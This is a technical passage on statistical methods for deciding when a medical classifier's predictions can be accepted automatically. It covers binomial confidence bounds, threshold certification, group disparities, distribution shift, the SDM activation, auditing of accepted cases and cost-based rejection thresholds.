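With fixed categories, a developer can get a valid guarantee by replacing the lower Venn probability with a confidence bound. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, either the model's accuracy in a given category is at least 1 − α or the system accepts no predictions in that category.

The bound comes from the binomial distribution. If the model made e errors on the n calibration cases in a category, the highest plausible error rate b is the solution of

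Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. The system accepts the category if b is at most α. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, credit this bound to Gascuel and Caraux and describe it as the tightest possible in this setting.

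With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows at most 4 errors in a category of 100 past cases, whereas the Venn rule allows 9. At that size, a category with a true accuracy of 0.85 passes the bound in about 0.04% of samples, compared with 5.5% under the Venn rule. The bound also rejects more good categories, since one with a true accuracy of 0.95 passes only 44% of the time, compared with 97% under the Venn rule. With 1,000 cases, the bound allows 84 errors and the Venn rule 99, and a category with a true accuracy of 0.95 passes both tests almost every time.

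If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Showing 99% accuracy with 95% confidence then takes 299 error-free cases, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. The next table gives the number of cases needed at 95% confidence.

| Accuracy to be shown | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

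These are minimums, and a developer should plan for more. A model with a true accuracy of 99.5% would get 299 cases in a row right only about 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test even though it is good enough.

Testing several categories also increases the number of cases needed in each. If a hospital tests 20 categories at 95% confidence each, it can expect up to one bad category to pass by luck. To be 95% sure that none does, it has to test each at δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the requirement for 99% accuracy from 299 error-free cases per category to 597. Few narrow categories will have that many.

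### Choosing a threshold without fooling oneself

A developer can instead rank all cases by one confidence score and look for the lowest threshold that meets the accuracy requirement. If the developer tried many thresholds on the same calibration data and kept the best-looking one, the accuracy estimate would be too optimistic, because some thresholds look good by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this in a method they call selection with guaranteed risk, which works as follows.

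1. It sorts the m calibration cases by the network's confidence.
2. It tries a threshold in the middle of the list, counts the errors among the accepted cases and computes the binomial bound. The search tries k thresholds in total, where k is log₂ m rounded up, so each bound uses δ/k instead of δ.
3. If the bound is below the target error rate, it lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold.
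4. It repeats this, halving the remaining range each time, and reports the final threshold with its bound.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. About 5,000 images were used to choose the thresholds and another 5,000 to check them, with the confidence level set at 99.9%. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

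The published bounds look too tight, however. At the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted calibration images. For those counts, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 1.3% at 99.9% confidence, or 1.5% with the correction for 13 thresholds, but the reported bound is 0.99%. Unless the researchers used more data than they describe, the experiment shows that the chosen thresholds worked well but doesn't establish the stated confidence. The published proof is also only a sketch, and it doesn't account for how each threshold in the search depends on the errors counted so far.

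Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid this second difficulty by fixing the list of thresholds before they look at the calibration data. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that the error rate among accepted cases is above α. The p-value is the binomial probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true rate were exactly α. They certify the threshold if its p-value is small enough.

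There are two main ways to correct for testing many thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed sequence testing tests the thresholds in order from the strictest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Both methods ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold meets the limit. The developer can then choose any of them, usually the one that accepts the most cases.

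The table shows an invented example with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Threshold | Accepted calibration cases | Wrong | Observed accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 3 | 98.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 11 | 97.3% | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 18 | 96.4% | 0.086 |
| 0.93 | 600 | 19 | 96.8% | 0.019 |

A developer who looked only at observed accuracy would choose 0.93, since accuracy is above 95% at all four thresholds. Fixed sequence testing certifies 0.99 and 0.97, then stops at 0.95 without testing 0.93, which would have passed on its own. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0125 and certifies only 0.99.

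The difference between Bonferroni and fixed sequence testing grows with the number of thresholds. With 1,001 thresholds, showing 99% accuracy at 95% confidence takes 986 error-free cases under Bonferroni and 299 under fixed sequence testing. But in fixed sequence testing, no threshold can be certified if the first test fails, and a test of the strictest threshold may fail because that threshold accepts too few cases. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a large photograph collection, with a 15% limit on errors, they left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. For a 1% limit, the sequence would have to start at a threshold that accepts several hundred images.

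*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the same procedure in terms of bounds. The procedure starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it as long as the upper bound on the error rate stays at or below α. The paper also explains that the simpler methods for controlling a loss don't apply because accuracy among accepted predictions doesn't always rise with the threshold.

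These methods work with any score, so a hospital could rank cases by their lower Venn probability and certify a cut-off on labelled cases not used to compute that probability. The Venn step would then only need to rank the cases well, and the guarantee would no longer depend on Proposition 1. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) makes a similar recommendation to developers who use one-label conformal sets to select reliable predictions. It argues that the higher accuracy of these sets comes from the network's confidence, not from the conformal procedure.

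### Accuracy by predicted class and by true class

An overall guarantee can still leave one class badly served. Suppose a system accepts 2,000 biopsies, with the following results.

| | Labelled cancer | Labelled benign | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cancer | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| True benign | 5 | 1,880 | 99.7% |
| Share of labels that are right | 95% | 98.9% | |

The bottom row gives accuracy by predicted class, and both figures are well above 90%. But the system labelled 17% of the accepted cancers benign, which only the right-hand column shows.

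The Venn-ADMIT rule counts outcomes among cases with the same predicted class, so its threshold applies to the bottom row. Schmaltz and Rasooly evaluated it by true class, the right-hand column, so even a corrected Proposition 1 would not have guaranteed the figures they report. This may be part of why two true classes in the CASP12 protein test fell slightly below 0.90, though chance could also explain it.

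A developer can certify accuracy for each true class, even though the system can't use the true class to decide which predictions to accept. *Learn then Test* allows several limits at once. For each threshold, the developer computes one p-value per class and uses the largest, so a threshold passes only if every class passes. This needs no extra correction for the number of classes, but it needs enough accepted cases of each one. To show with 95% confidence that the system correctly labels 99% of the accepted cancers, a hospital needs at least 299 accepted cancers, with none missed. If 1% of patients have cancer and the system accepts half of those cases, the hospital needs about 60,000 calibration cases.

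### How rejection can widen gaps between groups

A system that rejects by confidence ignores the patient's group, such as sex, age or hospital, even though it is usually known. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how this affects different groups on five datasets where models tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

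Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models rejected more cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited much less. On a dataset of sentence pairs, rejecting half of all cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a set of celebrity photographs, it fell as the model rejected more, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

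Jones and colleagues explain this through the margin, which equals the model's confidence when a prediction is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold rejects cases with margins near zero but still accepts confident errors. The next table shows the effect of rejecting every case with a confidence below 1 in three invented groups, whose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

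| Average margin | Accuracy with no rejection | Acceptance rate | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The strongest group gains the most accuracy and has more of its cases accepted. The second group gains less, so the gap between them widens from 24 points to 27. The third group, where the model is wrong more often than right, becomes less accurate. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric margins of this general shape, accuracy moves in one direction as the threshold rises, and the direction depends on the accuracy with no rejection.

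This implies that developers should reduce accuracy gaps before they add a reject option. Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO, a method designed to produce similar accuracy in every group, and found that rejection then improved accuracy in all groups. The method requires group labels during training, and many datasets lack them.

Later tests also found that abstaining doesn't make a classifier fair. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, abstaining reduced the error rate but changed the balance of outcomes between groups unpredictably. Methods that never abstained scored best on five of the six fairness measures. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the problem to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups, so the classifier abstains more often on their members.

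Another option is to change the rejection rule. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) compared ordinary rejection by uncertainty with a rule that also rejects predictions that appear unfair. On an income prediction task, ordinary rejection left a gap of 40 percentage points between the false negative rates of white men and black women. The fairness-aware rule made error rates nearly equal across groups when set to reject more predictions for unfairness, but ordinary rejection improved overall performance slightly more.

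Statistical bounds create a different inequality. A group with only 250 accepted calibration cases can't pass a test for 99% accuracy at 95% confidence, however good the model is, so the system has to reject all its members. Those people avoid unreliable predictions but may wait longer for an answer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects to confidence-based abstention because of its effect on small subgroups. It proposes abstaining only when there is enough evidence to rule out both possible answers for a subgroup. This protects small groups from rejection, but in medicine, a lack of evidence against a prediction is weak support for acting on it. A hospital would probably do better to collect more cases from the group.

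Multicalibration, the correction for overlapping groups from van der Laan and Alaa, matches averages over a whole group, so it doesn't guarantee that they match over the group's accepted members. A hospital that wants a guarantee for each group has to test the accepted cases in each one, and it can only test groups it has identified. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an automated search to find subgroups in data for a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these subgroups, a wider spread than across the groups in the patient records. Differences in prevalence explained only part of this spread. In one subgroup, the model correctly identified 98% of the patients with an enlarged heart but only 2% of those without one.

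## When deployment data differ from calibration data

The bounds in the last section hold only if the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same distribution. Hospitals replace scanners, take on new groups of patients and revise their definitions of disease, so this assumption may not hold for long.

### Three kinds of change

The mildest change is a new mix of familiar categories. A hospital that starts taking referrals from other clinics may see more atypical tissue, though each kind of tissue looks as it did before. New inputs can also appear within a category, for example when a new scanner produces slightly different colours and the system still sorts its slides into the old categories. Finally, the relation between input and label can change. If pathologists decide that a borderline growth no longer counts as cancer, the correct label for the same slide changes. Statisticians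 call the first two covariate shift, because only the inputs change, and the third concept shift.

Suppose a hospital requires a lower Venn probability of at least 0.95 and uses two categories, A and B, with 1,000 calibration cases each. The model was right about 970 cases in A and 800 in B. The lower Venn probabilities are 970/1,001 = 0.969 and 800/1,001 = 0.799, so the system accepts A and rejects B. The table shows what happens to the next 1,000 cases.

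| Situation | Cases in A | Acceptance rate | Errors among accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 60% | 18 | 97% |
| New mix | 200 | 20% | 6 | 97% |
| New scanner | 600 | 60% | 48 | 92% |
| New definition | 600 | 60% | 78 | 87% |

With the new mix, the model's accuracy over all 1,000 cases falls from 90% to 83%, but the accepted predictions are as reliable as before. The only downside is that people have to handle 800 cases instead of 400.

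The new scanner supplies 200 of the 600 slides in category A, and the model classifies only 82% of those correctly. The count of 970 in 1,000 came from the old scanner, so the system still accepts all 600. The new definition turns 60 correct predictions into errors. In both cases the acceptance rate stays at 60%, and the system's output does not reveal the problem.

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can look like a new mix of cases but do more harm. Suppose an accepted category holds 1,000 past cases that the model called cancer, of which 970 were cancer and 30 were benign. If cancers become ten times rarer and benign cases arrive as often as before, the category will receive 97 cancers for every 30 benign cases. Its "cancer" labels will then be right about 76% of the time, down from 97%, even though cancers and benign tissue look the same as before.

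### Reweighting the calibration cases

A hospital that knows how its inputs have changed can correct the calibration counts. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case a weight,

w(x) = (frequency of inputs like x in the new data) / (their frequency in the calibration data),

and replaces every count with a sum of weights. The same correction works for Venn prediction.

Suppose a category holds 1,000 calibration slides, and the classifier was correct on 873 of the 900 from an old scanner and 80 of the 100 from a new one. The unweighted lower Venn probability is 953/1,001 = 0.952, just above the 0.95 needed for acceptance. If the new scanner now produces half of the slides in this category, each of its calibration slides gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the old scanner's gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weights still sum to 1,000, but those of the correctly classified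 slides sum to only 885. For another slide from the new scanner, the lower Venn probability is 885/(1,000 + 5) = 0.881, so the system rejects it.

If the weights are exact, the validity theorem for Venn prediction survives. Its proof treats the new case as equally likely to be any member of its category. With weights, the new case is each member with a probability proportional to that member's weight, so the weighted share computed with the true label is still a calibrated probability. (The weighting in the Venn-ADMIT rule is a different technique, which changes only the new case's weight.)

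The hospital usually has to estimate the weights, for instance by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Errors in those estimates carry over into the counts. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. A common measure of it, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 360 in this example, although the category holds 1,000 cases.

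Weighting can't help with a scanner that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no cases from it to weight. It also can't help with a new definition of cancer, because the weights correct only for changes in the inputs. When the hospital can identify the cause of a shift, separate categories are often better. In this example, with a category for each scanner, the old scanner's slides would pass at 97% and the new scanner's would fail at 80%, whereas both would fail under the weighted count.

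### The SDM activation

Often nobody knows beforehand how the inputs will change. One response is to lower the model's confidence on any input far from familiar data. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out that research on abstaining has mostly dealt with errors on familiar data, while a separate line of research tries to detect unfamiliar inputs. The Similarity-Distance-Magnitude (SDM) activation, which Schmaltz introduced in 2025, accounts for both problems in one number.

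An activation in this sense is the last step of a classifier, which turns a score z for each class into a probability. The standard choice, softmax, raises the constant e ≈ 2.718 to the power of each score and divides by the total. The SDM activation changes the base and scales the exponent:

SDM(class i) = (2 + q)^(d · zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d · z_c), summed over all classes c.

Here q is the match count from the Venn-ADMIT rule, but without the upper limit of 25. A larger q gives a larger base, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

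For each class, the developer computes the share of calibration cases that lie farther from their nearest training example than the new case does, leaving out those with a match count of 0. The distance signal d is the smallest of these shares. If 40% of the calibration cancers and 10% of the benign calibration cases lie farther out than the new case, d is 0.1.

The scores z measure how strongly the model favours one class over another. The table gives the result for a biopsy with a score of 1 for "cancer" and −1 for "benign", where the odds of cancer are (2 + q)^(2d).

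| Case | q | d | Odds of cancer | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | not used | not used | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| Near, many matches | 98 | 0.9 | 3,981 | 0.9997 |
| Far, many matches | 98 | 0.1 | 2.51 | 0.72 |
| Far, no matches | 0 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Beyond the calibration data | any | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the new case is farther from the training data than every calibration case of at least one class, so d is 0. This makes every exponent 0 and every power 1, so all classes get the same probability. Softmax has no such adjustment, so an unusual input with extreme scores can get a probability close to 1.

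The distance check works only on inputs that the network places far from earlier data. As in the Venn-ADMIT rule, it measures distance between coordinates that a small trained layer computes. If that layer places a new scanner's slides among the old ones, d stays high and the check doesn't flag them. If it places them farther out, the change within a category becomes a change in the mix of categories, and the system rejects more cases instead of making more errors.

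The signal also has a drawback on familiar data. Because d is a rank among calibration cases, roughly half or more of ordinary cases get a value below 0.5, however good the model is. A high match count has to offset these low values.

### The high-reliability region

The activation alone doesn't decide which predictions to accept. For that, Schmaltz adds what he calls the SDM estimator in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*. It first combines the signals into one rescaled similarity,

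q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^p),

where p is the SDM probability of the predicted class. For the near case in the table, q′ is 98. For the far case with many matches it is only about 27, and for the far case with none it is 0.

The estimator then searches the calibration set for a region where the model is reliable. For a 95% requirement, the search runs as follows.

1. It discards the calibration cases with a q′ of 0, takes the lowest remaining q′ as a trial minimum, and keeps the cases at or above it.
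2. For each true class, it finds the cut-off that 95% of the remaining cases reach, where each case is scored by the SDM probability of its true class.
3. If every class's cut-off is at least 0.95, it stops. Otherwise it raises the minimum to the next q′ and repeats step 2.

The system accepts a new prediction if its q′ reaches the minimum and its SDM probability reaches the cut-off for the predicted class. If the cut-off for cancer is 0.96, at least 95% of the calibration cancers in the region have a probability of 0.96 or more for "cancer", so the system accepts them and labels them correctly. Even if it accepted all the rest with the wrong label, accuracy on accepted cancers would be at least 95%.

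If no minimum works, the system rejects everything. This can happen because the model is weak and makes too many errors even where its match counts are highest, or because there is too little data. With only 19 cancers, for example, a single error puts that class below 95%. Schmaltz recommends more or better data, a stronger model or a lower requirement.

The estimator replaces the Venn step with these class-conditional thresholds. It doesn't count outcomes under trial labels or return a probability set, so the Venn validity theorem doesn't apply. The thresholds address accuracy among examples that share a true class. For accuracy among examples that share a predicted class, the estimator relies on the SDM probability, and Schmaltz justifies this reliance by experiment.

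Even the accuracy by true class is an estimate and not a guarantee. The same calibration cases help choose the trained layer, set the distance scale and select the minimum, so they are no longer a fresh check on the finished rule. The procedure as published also has no minimum number of cases for the region. Schmaltz does offer a correction for sample size and recommends it for real applications, though he left it out of the main experiments. It subtracts

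ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

from d at the 95% level, where n is an effective sample size that grows with q′. With n = 100, ε is 0.136. In the biopsy example, a case with q = 98 and d = 0.4 would drop from a probability of 0.975 to 0.92 and fail a 0.95 requirement.

Schmaltz claims that the region is relatively robust to a new mix of cases with high and low signals, which corresponds to the new mix of categories above. He claims the same for label shift, because each true class has its own threshold. These thresholds protect accuracy by true class, but accuracy by predicted class can still fall sharply when cancer becomes rare. He also acknowledges that no method stays calibrated under every possible shift, and that a changed relation between input and label requires information from outside the estimator.

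### Tests on shifted and shuffled text

The published experiments use two open language models, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion), both far less capable than the models of 2026. For the first task, judging sentiment, Schmaltz trained and calibrated on 18,000 film reviews. He tested on 1,583 more reviews and on 4,750 social-media posts, which differ from the reviews in length, style and subject.

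In the second task, the system judges whether a factual statement is true. It was trained and calibrated on 6,000 statements built from templates, then tested on 245 statements written by a language model. This shift lowers accuracy, even though both sets look like simple statements to a human reader.

The requirement was 95% for every method. The simplest baseline accepts a prediction if the model's softmax probability is at least 0.95. Temperature scaling first divides all scores by a constant fitted to the calibration set. Adaptive conformal prediction accepts a prediction if its set at the 5% error level contains only one label. The Bayesian last layer treats the weights of the model's final layer as uncertain. Some baselines use a trained layer like the one in the SDM method, but with ordinary softmax. The table gives the accuracy among accepted predictions and the acceptance rate for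 Phi-3.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Social-media posts | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, original model | 0.93 at 98% | 0.78 at 96% | 0.84 at 97% |
| Temperature scaling, original model | 0.95 at 90% | 0.84 at 79% | 0.88 at 76% |
| Adaptive conformal, original model | 0.96 at 89% | 0.85 at 77% | 0.89 at 49% |
| Softmax, trained layer | 0.99 at 84% | 0.85 at 9% | 0.87 at 41% |
| Adaptive conformal, trained layer | 0.98 at 90% | 0.68 at 32% | 0.79 at 52% |
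| Bayesian last layer | 0.99 at 82% | 0.94 at 7% | 0.88 at 38% |
| SDM high-reliability region | 0.99 at 68% | 1.00 at 1% | 1.00 at 12% |

On the film reviews, the SDM estimator accepted the fewest cases. It was more accurate than the methods that use the original model, but no more accurate than softmax with a trained layer or the Bayesian last layer, which both accepted over 80%. On the two shifted tests, the SDM estimator was the only method in the table to stay above 95%, but it did so by rejecting almost everything. The rounded figures imply that it accepted somewhere between 24 and 47 of the 4,750 posts. The model with the SDM layer was right about 88% of the posts, so the estimator rejected more than 4,000 correct predictions. (Venn-ADMIT accepted 29% of a similar set of Twitter messages, though with a different model and a requirement of only 90%.)

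These samples are also too small to confirm the 95% target. Showing 95% accuracy with 95% confidence takes 59 cases without an error, as calculated in the last section, and the estimator accepted fewer than that on both shifted tests. It accepted about 29 factual statements and labelled all of them true, so it would not have helped a fact-checker catch false ones.

Part of the advantage may come from the trained layer rather than the rule for accepting predictions. Before any rejection, the layer trained with the SDM activation classified about 88% of the social-media posts correctly, compared with 59% for the layer trained with softmax. A fairer test of the acceptance rule would apply every method to the same trained layer at the same acceptance rate.

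The results for Mixtral are less one-sided. The SDM estimator accepted 74% of the film reviews with 99% accuracy, and about 2% of the posts with 95% accuracy. Accuracy on the accepted negative posts was 0.9487, which corresponds to 37 right out of 39. The Bayesian last layer accepted more of the posts (about 12%) with slightly higher accuracy (96%), but only 79% of its "negative" labels were right.

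On the factual statements, the search found no reliable region for Mixtral at 95%. When Schmaltz lowered the requirement to 94%, the search found one, and the estimator accepted 46% of the calibration cases and 19% of the test statements. It was 96% accurate on the test statements it accepted. A failed search is therefore a useful warning, but a crude one, because lowering the requirement by one point can raise acceptance from none to almost half of the calibration cases.

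Schmaltz also shuffled the words in each test text. The original Phi-3.5 model still had a softmax probability of at least 0.95 on 95% of the shuffled reviews, but only 60% of those predictions were right. The SDM estimator accepted fewer than 1% of the shuffled reviews with Phi-3.5 and none with Mixtral. On shuffled factual statements, for which Schmaltz always counted "false" as the correct answer, softmax with a trained layer accepted 24% and got four-fifths of those wrong. The SDM estimator accepted none at the 95% requirement.

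The baselines didn't fail every shuffled test, however. Softmax with a trained layer accepted a quarter of the shuffled reviews and classified 97% of those correctly. Shuffled reviews still contain words such as "awful" and "superb", so a model can often get the sentiment right.

Schmaltz is the sole author of these papers and founded Reexpress AI, the company that develops the SDM methods. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* appeared in July 2026 in the conference series *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The code is public, but no independent group seems to have published a replication. The experiments don't include Venn-ADMIT or Venn-Abers as baselines, and they don't use medical data. Schmaltz (2025) addresses the high rejection rates in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models*, which reports fewer abstentions after fine-tuning the language model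 itself with an SDM layer.

### Auditing accepted cases

No method can detect every shift from the inputs alone, so a hospital has to keep checking a random sample of the accepted predictions against correct labels. People also label the rejected cases when they review them, but those labels can't replace the audit because they come from different categories than the accepted cases.

Suppose a pathologist rereads 100 randomly chosen accepted slides each week without seeing the model's label, and the hospital suspends automatic acceptance if the model mislabeled 8 or more. The binomial distribution gives the chance of suspension.

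| True error rate among accepted | Suspension in a given week | Suspension within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% | 42% |
| 8% | 55% | 96% |
| 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The 3%, 8% and 13% rows correspond to the unchanged hospital, the new scanner and the new definition in the first example. The audit usually catches the new definition in the first week. It may take several weeks to catch the new scanner, which causes about 30 extra errors a week among 600 accepted cases. A lower limit would catch the scanner sooner, but would also suspend a system that is working properly more often. With the limit at 8, such a false alarm occurs about once in two years.

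The audit's accuracy depends on its labels. If the pathologist misreads 2% of the slides, even a perfect model will appear to be wrong about 2% of the time. A random sample also contains few predictions of a rare class. If 1% of the accepted predictions are "cancer", a sample of 100 slides will include one such prediction on average, so the hospital should draw a separate sample for each predicted class.

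### Tracking the acceptance rate and suspending the system

A hospital can calculate the acceptance rate without labels, so it can check the rate every day. With 200 cases a day and a normal rate of 60%, the system should accept about 120. By chance alone, the daily count should fall outside 99 to 141 less than once a year.

How clearly the acceptance rate signals a change in the data depends on the acceptance rule. In Schmaltz's tests with Phi-3.5, moving from film reviews to social-media posts cut the SDM estimator's acceptance rate from 68% to 1%. Under the plain softmax rule, the rate fell only from 98% to 96%, while accuracy among accepted predictions fell from 93% to 78%. With adaptive conformal sets on the trained layer, the rate fell from 90% to 32%, also a clear warning, though many of the predictions still accepted were wrong.

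A fall in the acceptance rate is a reason to audit more cases straight away. It doesn't by itself justify suspension, because a new mix of familiar categories can also lower the rate while leaving the accepted predictions reliable. A sudden rise calls for the same extra auditing, since it could mean that unfamiliar inputs are landing in a trusted category.

The hospital should write the suspension rule before the system goes into use, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. The rule should name the number of audit errors that triggers suspension, the person responsible, and the staff who will take over the cases. It should also require suspension before any planned change, such as a new scanner, a software update or a revised definition of disease. Waiting for an audit to detect a known change exposes patients to avoidable errors. If the change affects only one category or one scanner,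 the hospital can suspend acceptance there and leave the rest running.

To restart the system, the hospital needs enough labelled cases from the new conditions for it to pass the same binomial test as before. The SDM method has an advantage here because a developer can add labelled cases to the stored training examples without retraining the model. Slides similar to the added ones will then tend to have higher match counts if the model classified the added slides correctly, and lower counts if it did not. Adding slides doesn't change the class predictions, but it does change the match counts and distances, so the developer should recompute the thresholds and check them on other labelled slides.

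## Setting the acceptance threshold from the costs of error and review

The examples so far used a preset threshold, such as 0.90 or 0.95. A hospital can instead derive the threshold from the cost of acting on a wrong prediction and the cost of having someone review the case.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong accepted prediction costs 2,000 on average, in any currency, and a review costs 50. If a prediction is right with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 2,000. A review costs 50 whatever p is, as long as the reviewer is always right. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

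(1 − p) × 2,000 < 50, which means p > 1 − 50/2,000 = 0.975.

The acceptance threshold for p, the probability that the prediction is correct, is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. This is Chow's rule, from Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. It selects the option with the lower expected cost in each case, so no other rule based on p has a lower expected total cost.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so once a review costs more than half as much as an error, the system should accept every prediction.

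The rule also works only if p is calibrated. If the model outputs 0.98 for a group of cases but classifies only 90% of them correctly, the system accepts them at an average cost of 200 each, four times the cost of review. Good calibration on average may not prevent this. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small.

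### Reviewers who make mistakes

If reviewers get 3% of the cases sent to them wrong, and their errors cost as much as the model's, a review has an expected cost of 50 + 0.03 × 2,000 = 110. The system should now accept when (1 − p) × 2,000 < 110, so the threshold falls to 0.945. With a reviewer error rate of r, the general rule is

accept if p > 1 − r − (review cost)/(error cost).

The threshold never exceeds the reviewer's accuracy, 1 − r, however much an error costs. Doubling the error cost to 4,000 raises the threshold only from 0.945 to 0.9575. A hospital can therefore set a usable threshold without knowing the exact cost of a wrong diagnosis, provided it knows how often its reviewers are wrong.

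Whoever sets the threshold has to measure the reviewers' error rate on the rejected cases, because these are usually harder than the rest. Suppose reviewers are wrong about 1% of all slides but 3% of the rejected ones. Using the 1% figure would set the threshold at 0.965 instead of 0.945, and the system would send out the cases in between, which it could handle itself at lower expected cost. The measurement also needs a more reliable source of truth than the reviewer, such as an expert panel or the patient's later diagnosis.

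Even reviewers' average error rate over all rejected cases can be misleading. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of the cases that the model rates below 0.80 but only 1% of those it rates between 0.90 and 0.97, the average might well be 3%. But moving the threshold affects only the cases near it, where the reviewers' error rate is 1%, so 0.965 would be the right threshold after all. A hospital with enough data should therefore measure reviewers' errors in that range separately.

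### When the probability is a set

A Venn predictor returns several probabilities for the predicted class. The system accepts the prediction if all of them are above the threshold and rejects it if all of them are below. If some are above and some are below, the data don't determine which option has the lower expected loss, so the hospital has a reason to gather more information.

| Past predictions in the category | Probability set | Result at a threshold of 0.945 |
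|---|---|---|
| 970 of 1,000 right | {0.969, 0.970} | accept |
| 930 of 1,000 right | {0.929, 0.930} | reject |
| 9 of 9 right | {0.90, 1.00} | gather information |

The information can be about the patient or the category. In *Confident Predictability*, a study that classified tumours from gene activity, one patient who did not have cancer had an estimated cancer probability of 0.837, with a confidence interval from 0.579 to 1. The paper suggests further non-invasive tests for such a patient instead of a diagnosis.

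For the category in the last row, the hospital can send each new case to a reviewer and add the confirmed diagnosis to the calibration set. If the model is right on 97 of the first 99 cases, the prediction set becomes {0.97, 0.98} and the system can start accepting the model's predictions. The diagnoses need confirmation because reviewers' mistakes would distort the count.

Large categories rarely produce a straddling set, because their sets are narrow and don't allow for sampling error. If the model was right about 946 of 1,000 past cases, the set is {0.945, 0.946} and the system barely accepts, although the true accuracy could plausibly be 0.93. But mistakes this close to the threshold cost little. At 0.93, accepting costs 140 per case instead of 110.

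Width alone is a poor reason to reject a set. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) tested a reject-if-wide rule on intervals for numerical predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, width scored 0.378 at identifying the intervals that missed the true value. Wide intervals miss less often, so the rule tends to discard intervals that contain the true value. Width can also mislead with Venn sets. At a threshold of 0.945, the narrow set {0.60, 0.61} fails and the wider set {0.95, 1.00} passes.

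*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a rule that rejects cases only for lack of knowledge. It rejects a case when the expected regret (the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor) exceeds the cost of rejection. Under this rule, {0.60, 0.61} gives little reason to reject, because more data would hardly improve the prediction. This makes sense when nobody can do better than an informed guess. But a pathologist can often do better by using another stain, so a hospital should count the whole cost of an error, not just the regret.

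### The lower value or the merged value

A hospital could instead merge the two Venn-Abers probabilities into one and apply Chow's rule to the result. At high thresholds, this makes surprisingly little difference. If the lower probability is L and the set has width w, the usual merged value p satisfies

p = L + w × (1 − p).

A merged probability p of 0.945 lies only 5.5% of the way from the lower probability to the upper one. For {0.90, 1.00}, the merged value is 0.909, so the merged rule rejects the case, while a plain average of 0.95 would lead to acceptance. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives a second merging formula, which moves the midpoint towards one half by an amount that grows with the width. For the same set, it yields 0.905.

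The choice between the two rules matters more when the threshold is lower. If review costs 600 and is always right, the threshold is 1 − 600/2,000 = 0.70. A set of {0.66, 0.86} has a merged value of about 0.717, so the merged rule accepts the case and the cautious rule doesn't.

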